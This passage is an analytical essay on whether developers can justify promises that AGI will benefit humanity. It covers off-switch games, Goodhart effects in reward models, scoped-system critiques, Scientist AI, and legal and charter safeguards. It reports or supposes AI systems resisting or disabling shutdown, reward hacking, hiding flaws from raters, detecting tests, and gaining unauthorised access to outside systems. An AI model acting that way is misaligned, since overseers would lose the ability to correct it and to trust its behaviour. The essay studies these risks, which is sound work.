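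Some readers objected that such predictions don't require intelligence. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path to the hole at the bottom of the machine. Another, in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, observed that a long run of coin tosses comes out close to half heads. A third reader suggested a better comparison, a thermostat. Its owner can predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat adjusts for the weather and the number of people in the room. Similarly, a driver who finds a road closed can take another route to the same destination, whereas a pinball ends up somewhere else if the hole is blocked. A prediction based on goals can therefore hold in circumstances the forecaster never considered, which makes it attractive for an open-ended technology.

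Yudkowsky's passenger has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city well enough. Applied to AI, the argument becomes:

1. The system has the right goals.
2. Its goals stay right as it becomes more capable and meets new situations.
3. It is competent enough to achieve them in the circumstances it will face.
4. Therefore its results will probably be good, whatever it does to achieve them.

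Benchmarks give some support to the third premise, but whether a system is competent enough to achieve its goals also depends on the opposition. Kasparov still wanted to win in 1997, but the computer Deep Blue beat him. Competence also doesn't help us if the system's goals are wrong, just as Kasparov's skill and desire to win let his opponents predict their own defeat.

The first premise is easy to overlook because it clearly holds in Yudkowsky's examples, where the rules of chess define a win and the passenger has told the driver where to go. "Good for humanity" has no such definition, so the argument still depends on a kind of specification. The developer no longer has to write down what the system will do, but still has to convey somehow what it should aim for. A good record may not show that this has worked. A driver who has always stopped at the airport might have been heading for the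 petrol station beside it, and the passenger wouldn't find out unless the petrol station moved.

### A machine that does not know what people want

Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, thinks people can hardly ever write down their objectives completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. His example is social media algorithms, which typically choose what people see to get more clicks. Russell argues that they learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably, and that this may be adding to political extremism. A more capable machine with a fixed objective might also resist being switched off, because it could not then achieve the objective.

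Russell wants machines to pursue our objectives instead of their own. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, he calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions "can be expected to achieve our objectives". He proposes three principles:

1. The machine aims only to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out unsure what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them, ultimately, from how people behave.

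Researchers study such machines as *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities as it watches the person. If this worked, designers would only need to build a machine that learned the right goals and accepted correction in the meantime, instead of specifying those goals themselves.

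### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests the second part of that idea mathematically. In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the machine does not. The machine can wait for the person's decision, act at once (disabling its off switch if necessary) or switch itself off.

| Machine's choice | Payoff if the person presses the switch | Payoff if the person does not |
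|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational person presses the switch only when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the machine U or zero, whichever is larger, so it can never do worse than acting at once or switching itself off. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the machine's beliefs. Δ is above zero whenever the machine thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

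*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through Russell's example of a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The assistant treats every value of the booking to Alice from −40 to 60 as equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth only 40.5. An assistant that was certain of Alice's wishes would gain nothing by asking.

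The result also depends on people making good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They show that if the machine's belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ²s − |μ|c

Here, s measures how much the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait if it is uncertain, and less if people often overrule it without good cause.

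Neth shows that even a small chance of error in Alice's answer can remove the benefit of asking her. She might lie, deceive herself, or speak too unclearly for the assistant to understand. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking in the second example is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation gives the other error rates in this table.

| Values the assistant thinks equally likely | Value of booking at once | Value of asking if Alice makes no mistakes | Error rate above which asking is worse |
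|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

A confident assistant may be right to trust its own judgment over an unreliable answer, but that depends on its starting beliefs. The design was meant to avoid the difficulty of specifying goals, and Neth points out that these beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. Russell imagines a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. A machine confident enough that people would accept this might go ahead without asking.

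Designers also can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also assumed that the machine could learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

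### When the machine knows something the person does not

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

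| Computer's version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Even a perfectly rational user is better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without permission. If the assistant told the user which code it had, it could safely ask every time, and the average would be 2. But people may not be able to take in everything a very capable system knows, and Garber and colleagues show that partial communication can make a machine ask less often, as can giving the person more information.

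Learning people's preferences is difficult too. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about a person's preferences. In their example, a machine learns a cook's taste in risotto by seeing which of two amounts of butter the cook prefers. Such comparisons can reveal the order of the cook's preferences but not their strength, which the hotel calculation requires. The machine would need other evidence, such as choices between gambles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that a machine should not try to get itself switched off either, and should otherwise do its work well.

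Russell hopes for machines that are "provably beneficial", but Neth thinks this hope faces a dilemma. With strong assumptions, such as perfect access to our preferences, one can prove a theorem that a machine will always defer to us, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more machines but prove much less. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the theorem, so we can learn little from it about the AI people use now. Developers mostly train those models to score well on a measure of what people want.

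### Goals that are nearly right

In a common form of training, people rate a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. The predicted rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people value, and it always contains some error. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. How much less reliable it becomes depends on the kind of error.

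Let V be the true value of a plan and X the error in its score, so that the score is S = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. Value and error are then interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

E[V | S = s] = s/2

A plan that scores 10 has an expected true value of only 5, but one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10, so choosing higher scores still helps. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is a tenth of the score.

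The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not nearly as rare as in a normal distribution. A very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, whereas with normal errors a score of 10 is far more likely to combine a value of 5 with an error of 5 than to come from an error of 10 alone. For example, if the true value is normal with a variance of 1 and the probability density of large errors falls as 1/x⁴, the expected true value of a plan with a high score s is roughly 4/s.

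| Score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | about 0.2 |
| 40 | 20 | about 0.1 |

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the intuition behind this effect, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually does no better than choosing at random. A common safeguard is to penalise a model for departing too far from its original behaviour, but this may not help, because a model could behave as before almost all the time, get a huge score from a few badly overrated answers and incur almost no penalty.

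Kwa and colleagues also tested two openly available models that predict ratings. Most results suggested light tails, which is encouraging, but one test was ambiguous and later rating models may behave differently.

They expect that in practice errors are not independent of true value. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gave a good reason. An expert can judge an ordinary research proposal fairly well, but may badly overrate one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The errors are then largest where the plans are worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such cases. If a is the variance of the true value, b that of the error and c their covariance (positive when they tend to rise together), then for normal distributions the expected true value at a high score s is close to

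(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × s

When a and b are equal, the fraction is one half regardless of the covariance. But if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is minus a quarter. A plan that scores 10 then has an expected true value of −2.5, and plans with higher scores are worse on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that a measure can become negatively correlated with its goal under some heavy-tailed errors.

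More capable systems can search more plans and find ones that score higher, so a proxy that was good enough for a weak system may fail for a strong one. This is a problem for the second premise, that goals stay right as capability grows. The danger is smallest where people can reliably check the answers, as with formal proofs, so AI's successes in mathematics are weak evidence that similar training will produce good advice or good policy.

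### Whether trained goals carry over to new situations

A system also has to keep the right goals in situations that its training did not cover. The reader who criticised *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of smiles. A smile on a human-looking face usually means that somebody is happy, but it would no longer be evidence of happiness in a world with many more lifeless copies of people than real ones. A system that had learned to produce as many smiles as possible could pass every test in ordinary conditions and go wrong only once it could make the copies.

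Proxies have already failed in practice. Kwa and colleagues cite an AI system that learned to get a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. They also cite a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that if training on predicted ratings moves a language model too far from its original behaviour, the model's true performance starts to fall. Researchers could recognise both failures because they had another way of judging the results, such as checking whether the racer completed the course. There is no agreed measure for judging whether a system's results are good for humanity.

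The problem is harder to spot when raters see only part of what a system does. Garber and colleagues cite research showing that training on such ratings can lead a system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. A developer who then checked the system with similar raters would wrongly conclude that its goals were right.

Researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, so developers rely largely on how it behaves in tests. Good results are stronger evidence when the tests differ from the training, because a system that had learned only the training cases would probably fail them. They are weaker evidence if, as METR warned, models can tell when they are being tested. The known failures show that training can produce the wrong goals, but not how often, so they weaken the second premise without refuting it.

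### What to expect when nobody knows the goals

Even if nobody can verify what goals a future AGI will have, and people are bad at predicting new technology, confident predictions of disaster may still be right. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that this depends on whether success or failure is the default. In commercial aviation, success is the default, and an accident usually takes several independent failures at once. A new computer program usually fails the first time, often because of several bugs that could each crash it. When failure is the default, ignorance is a reason for concern, as it would be for a company that learned its security engineers did not understand the system they were protecting.

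The essay does allow doubt to lower the estimated risk somewhat. In a sample calculation, someone whose picture of the future implies a 99% chance of catastrophe lowers the estimate to 90% because the picture may be wrong. The reduction comes from particular ways events might go better than expected, such as regulation that gives researchers another ten years.

Several commenters replied that treating AGI as a case of default failure already assumes a lot about it, for instance that the system will pursue long-term plans coherently and that developers will not get several chances to correct it. One commenter suggested that kindness might be correlated with intelligence, and that even a slight correlation would make the future look very different. The essay's author answered that there were reasons to expect default failure, but that the essay left the detailed case for it to others.

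The commenters are right that a prediction of failure by default needs an argument, and so does a prediction of success by default. Ignorance alone does not produce a probability. Someone who divides the possible outcomes into good and bad might give each a 50% chance, while someone who knows no more but divides them into good for everyone, good for a few and bad for all might give each a third. Developers do not choose goals at random, so it is also not enough to say that most possible goals are bad. But developers select strongly for a proxy for what they want, so the errors may not be random either.

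It is more useful to ask whether developers can learn from their failures, since programs become reliable after people find and fix many bugs. Anthropic found the cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and it then made changes, which is some evidence that developers can learn this way. But one case went unnoticed for seven months, so a more serious failure might also go unnoticed at first. Suppose someone thinks success and failure are equally likely to be the default, and expects a good result 95% of the time if success is the default and 10% if failure is. They should then expect a good result 52.5% of the time. A bad result is therefore far from certain, but 52.5% is much too low to support a promise of benefit.

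### Whose preferences count

The off-switch game has only one human player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that at the extreme this player could represent the whole human race. But people have different preferences, and somebody in particular would control the switch. A system that did what its owner wanted could harm everyone else.

Russell counts the problem of satisfying many people's preferences among the open ones. A machine that tries to do this must decide how to treat the preferences of people who want others to suffer, and of people who want to be richer than their neighbours, which not everyone can be. It must also compare the strength of different people's wishes. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to Ann and −6 to Ben. The total is +4, so the plan seems worthwhile. But each number only describes how the plan compares with other things the same person wants. Ben's choices are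 equally consistent with a scale twice as large, on which the plan is worth −12 to him and the total is −2. Observing more of his choices would not settle which scale to use, because that is a moral question.

People's preferences also change, and changing them might be easier for a machine than satisfying them. Russell thinks social media algorithms change their users' preferences in this way. Even without manipulation, someone has to decide whether to count what people want now or what they will want after living with the technology for twenty years.

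A company's charter can name humanity as the beneficiary, but the system still needs a rule for when people want opposite things. Russell notes that a machine unsure of our preferences will generally avoid changing things it does not know the value of, and will prefer actions that give people more options. This helps when people's options do not conflict, but a dam that gives one town more water may leave another with less. A system that pursued only goals almost everyone shares, such as curing painful diseases, would avoid many of these disputes, but it would also deliver much less than developers promise from AGI.

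## Limiting the technology to a defined purpose

Some critics think a company cannot show that an AI system will do good if it cannot state what the system is for. They want developers to give up on AGI and build systems whose purpose they can write down and test for, much as drug makers test a drug for the use on its label.

### Why testers need a scope

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru used to design electronic circuits. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explains that each component in a circuit comes with a datasheet that describes how the maker tested it and which uses the tests support or rule out. A component may be suitable for railways but not for life-support machines. Gebru found nothing similar in AI, so she and her colleagues proposed datasheets for training data and later "model cards" for models.

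Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have since used the same engineering idea against AGI. Their argument, which Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises, runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers show that a system is safe by testing it under the conditions in which people will normally use it.
2. Those conditions depend on what the system is for.
3. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, has no normal conditions.
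4. Nobody can therefore design tests to find out what people should and should not use it for.
5. Such a system is unsafe, and developers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

Gebru and Torres also call present AI models "unscoped and thus unsafe". They trace the pursuit of AGI to the eugenics movement, but their argument about testing doesn't depend on that history. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly thinks AGI is too ill-defined to evaluate rigorously, according to the institute's *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*.

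The fourth step is too strong. A hospital that wants a general model to summarise patients' notes can test it on patients' notes. The British testers who found that Mythos Preview could attack computer networks did not need to know what the model was for. But without a list of uses, nobody can tell when they have tested enough to judge the whole system. The fifth step is also too strong. An untested system may be safe, so the argument shows only that nobody has established its safety. That is still a serious problem for a developer who promises that the system will benefit everyone.

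A general system can be tested if someone has specified what it should produce. A computer processor, for example, has no particular use, but engineers can test it thoroughly because its designers have written down the correct result of every instruction. Language models have no such specification covering everything a person might ask.

A stated purpose doesn't guarantee that a system works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that AI systems already in use "often do not work", and complained that policymakers tend not to ask whether a system provides any benefit. Police forces have used software to predict crime, and employers have used it to choose staff, without good evidence that it was effective, even though its purpose was easy to state. Gebru came to doubt that companies would document their systems voluntarily, because doing it properly might delay a product from one month to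 three years. She wants a law that puts the burden of proof on them.

### AGI as a goal for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to the whole field. It describes six traps that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and argues that AGI makes all of them worse. People who use the term seem to agree on a goal when they do not. Its vagueness makes scientific claims harder to refute, and a definition that looks purely technical can contain a judgement about what matters. Money or luck can make a poor goal popular, and many of the people affected have no say in it.

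OpenAI's definitions of AGI illustrate several of these problems. Its charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But the company reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other, and people outside the two companies could be worse off whichever one it met.

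The remaining trap, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt", is closest to Gebru and Torres's argument. Developers run up this debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do and for whom. It resembles technical debt in programming, where a shortcut saves work now but causes more later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including a wide variety of tasks, a wide variety of inputs, and success on data that the system has not seen before. A model can be general in one sense but not another, so "generality will bring benefits" is too vague to test.

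They recommend many specific goals instead, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. They admit that keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better, for instance through levels like those for driverless cars, may avoid some of the traps. They still reject this option, because people mostly want AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, and because the word attracts hype however carefully someone defines it.

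If the field does want a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. They rightly point out that established methods can show whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers, but those methods work only after someone has chosen the people and the need.

The history they cite supports their call for a variety of approaches better than their call for specific goals. They recall that researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's AI, for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules. Expert systems had clear purposes, so a rule favouring clear purposes would not have prevented the neglect of deep learning.

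### Limiting what a system can do by itself

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes allowing some general systems but limiting their power. He describes full AGI as a combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). In his view, the most acute risks come from systems that have a high degree of all three. He wants the law to discourage that combination and leave developers much freer to build systems that lack at least one of them.

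In the short term, he would rely mainly on liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove they had been careless. They could face ordinary liability instead by making a safety case that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Liability |
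|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes | No | At driving | Ordinary |
| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary |
| System that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict |

Aguirre would add hard caps on computing power, mainly to prevent superintelligence. Training could use at most 10²⁷ operations, more than any developer had used by March 2025, and a running system could use at most 10²⁰ operations a second. By his very rough estimate, a chatbot of that period needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to write as fast as a person. The second cap would allow the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 such chatbots working together. He accepts that caps this high would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he also wants strict liability and, later, licences.

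Aguirre uses the term Tool AI for systems that stay within his limits, but such a system may still have no defined use. For example, he would accept a passive system that answers any question, but it would be unscoped by Gebru and Torres's standard. His limits may well make AI safer, but a developer who followed them could still be unable to say who would benefit from the system or how.

### A predictor without goals

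AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants AI to be general and intelligent but without goals. LawZero, a non-profit where he is scientific director, divides agency into the actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. It aims to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Scientists could use it to speed up research, and developers could use it to block harmful actions by other AI systems or to help build more capable AI safely.

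*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a predictor would work. First, software would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. A web page's statement that a drug is harmless would become a record that a certain author said so on a certain date. The system would then have to explain why the author wrote it, and one possible explanation among others would be that the drug is harmless.

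Next, developers would train a predictor to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the data. They would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them, but this predictor would get no such signal.

Finally, separate code that people could inspect would decide whether to release each answer. It would ask the predictor for the probability of a particular harm if the answer were released, p₁, and if it were withheld, p₀. The code would withhold the answer if

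log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. If α is 1, an answer can multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. The code would then block an answer that raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but release one that raised it from 20% to 40%. Designers would need a stricter threshold for harms that were already likely.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite the check, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in many answers in a coordinated way, and the proof assumes that training does not favour such coordinated errors. As a simplified example, suppose the harm requires ten particular errors, each with an independent 1% chance. The chance of all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. But if a single fault that causes all ten errors has a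 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the overall chance is at least 1 in 1,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption about training.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons for this assumption, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that could test it. They have specified what the software that rewrites the data must achieve but have not finished a method for achieving it. Their proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems that use the predictor to act.

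Scientist AI would have something close to a specification even though nobody could list its uses. Its purpose would be to give probabilities that fit the evidence, which people could test. For example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely should turn out to be true. This check works only for questions whose answers people eventually learn, and a system that passed it on everyday questions might still be wrong about a new virus. Accurate predictions can also help a poisoner as much as a doctor, so a good score would not show that the system did more good than harm.

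Critics doubt that a system built to predict can be limited to prediction. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader points out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone uses its ratings to choose moves. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. The code that checks answers is meant to block dangerous ones, but it relies on the same predictor to estimate the danger.

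### How the law handles purpose

Product law often starts from what a product is for. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk because of its purpose, while software that recommends films generally does not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

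This approach did not fit models with no particular purpose, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. ChatGPT appeared the following year, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models to the 2024 Act. Developers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model could pose risks on a very large scale, its developer must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

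The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Legislators could not sort these models by purpose, so they used a quantity developers can measure before anyone knows how people will use a model. Aguirre also relies on computing power but admits that it is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Purpose matters again when a company puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants, because the company takes on a provider's duties.

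The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI and not prohibiting AGI or superintelligence. The Act also does not require the developer of a general-purpose model to show that the model does more good than harm, as a drug company must for a drug.

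Under American medical-device law, the FDA can approve a product that will change. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

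A company that sells software for detecting strokes on brain scans might get FDA permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the software still finds a stated share of strokes. The company could not use that permission to make the software detect tumours, because the FDA expects the changed device to keep its intended use.

The regulator does not have to know exactly what the next version will be like, because it has approved a range within which the device may change. An AI developer could propose a similar range for a general model, but comparing versions would be much harder. When the company retrains its stroke software, it can measure the new version against the old one on the same task. Retraining a general model may change thousands of skills at once, including some that nobody thought to measure. Change control plans are therefore better suited to products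 built from a general model than to the model itself.

### What people would lose without generality

Much of AI's benefit may come from its generality. If a specialised tool costs $5 million to build and test, nobody will make one for a task worth $100,000 a year. A general model can do that task at little extra cost, and there may be many such tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much they valued chatbots, which are general tools, but the survey does not show how much of that value depended on generality.

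Aguirre thinks people could have almost everything they want from AI without AGI. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. He argues that because physicists and doctors already exist, it makes more sense to give them better tools than to replace them. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb's guess that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of exceptional growth. These examples show that narrow systems can be very useful, but they don't show that such systems could provide nearly all the benefits of general ones.

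A system with a stated purpose can also produce benefits that nobody foresaw. A system built only to prove or disprove mathematical statements could have found the unexpected connection behind the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, and mathematicians could still have checked its proofs. People do not need to know the result beforehand if they know how to recognise a good one, which is much easier in mathematics than in politics.

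Aguirre calls slower progress on curing disease "a real cost" of waiting for safe AGI. But he argues that if AGI has benefits that tools cannot provide, people can wait until it is safe and "almost everyone" will still enjoy them. At the present death rate, around 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait, or roughly one in thirteen of those now alive. So "almost everyone" is reasonable for a delay of a few years, but not several decades.

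### Whether limits would last

Users can also ignore a stated purpose. Doctors, for example, may prescribe drugs for conditions not on the label. Gebru describes how Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and police then arrested him. The software was meant for translating posts, but someone appears to have treated its output as evidence of a threat, and the fluent wording gave no sign of a mistake. Narrow tools have fewer abilities to misuse, but some of them may be dangerous in themselves. Aguirre suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

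Competition also pushes developers towards the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent. Autonomy lagged behind the other two properties when he wrote in March 2025, but METR's time-horizon result for Mythos Preview shows how far it had advanced by May 2026. He warns that it may be easy to turn a general and highly capable system into an autonomous one. Bengio has also moved towards agents. Introducing a 2026 interview with him, Wiblin says customers' demand for agents was the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI, and reports that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics also fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

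Governments could enforce limits on computing power more easily than limits on software, because a single company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips and another manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre proposes chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. But better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap on computing power. He cites research in which the computing power needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most advanced AI followed that trend, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations would need only about 10²⁵ after five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and at least the United States and China would have to agree to it. Aguirre accepts that the caps will become harder to maintain and defends them mainly as a way to gain time and control.

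### Testing one use at a time

A developer might try to answer Gebru and Torres by keeping the general model and making separate claims for each of its uses. A company could build a programming assistant from Mythos Preview, for example, and test whether it helps programmers. The results would be much better evidence than a promise to benefit humanity, but the underlying model would still be able to break into computer networks. Every product that gives users full access to the model includes its dangerous abilities, and favourable tests of many separate uses could all miss them.

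Gebru and Torres are therefore right that tests cannot support a claim of benefit for an unscoped system as a whole. Whether developers should build only scoped systems also depends on what people would lose by giving up generality, which nobody has measured. Aguirre's statement that tools can provide almost everything people want is itself a prediction of benefit. Where those tools have stated purposes, people can test the prediction one tool at a time and stop using any that disappoint.

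## Relying on the developer's charter and governance

AI developers cannot list what AGI will do, so they ask the public to trust the organisation that will control it. They point to its mission, its legal form and the people who choose its directors. A parent who leaves money to a child relies on a trustee in a similar way, because the parent cannot foresee everything the child will need. The trustee must act for the child, and a court can enforce that duty.

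No contract covers every situation, and the economist Oliver Hart showed that when something happens that a contract doesn't mention, the result depends on who has the right to decide. A mission to benefit humanity leaves almost everything undecided, so its value as a safeguard depends on who interprets it, who can overrule them, and who can take them to court.

### How the missions changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that would advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In later tax filings it described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its current mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that critics objected to the loss of "safely". Jesse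 Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies these companies, thinks the omission matters little because OpenAI still has safety obligations to state attorneys general.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Willison (2026) quotes the company's original legal purpose as developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later changed the ending. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

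OpenAI promises a result in its mission, even if another company builds AGI first, while Anthropic's mission describes a way of working and the aim behind it. If Anthropic developed AI responsibly and the result was still a disaster, it could argue that it had kept to its purpose.

### What the law requires

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Ortutay (2026) gives an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis in the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter in 2022 than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors could hardly refuse, even if they thought he was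 the wrong person to run it. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have given weight to that concern.

The statute does not say how much weight each interest should get. In general, directors comply if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. This protects directors who want to put the public first but puts little pressure on others to do so.

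Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If a listed company is worth $1 trillion, $2 million is two millionths of its value, so a group of critics could afford enough shares to sue. They would still have to win under the lenient standard. Someone who owns no shares can bring an ordinary claim for an injury, but cannot ask a court to make the directors weigh the public's interests properly.

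Anthropic recognised this weakness in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains that the company's legal form permits directors to balance public and private interests but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Anthropic added another body, the Trust, for this reason.

A non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the foundation as a charity. When they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on matters of safety and security. Public officials can therefore act for people who own no shares, which is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement. But Fried told Gioino that if the agreement got in the way of a share sale, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general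 to change it.

### Who chooses the directors

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in most disputes between the two, the same people would be on both sides.

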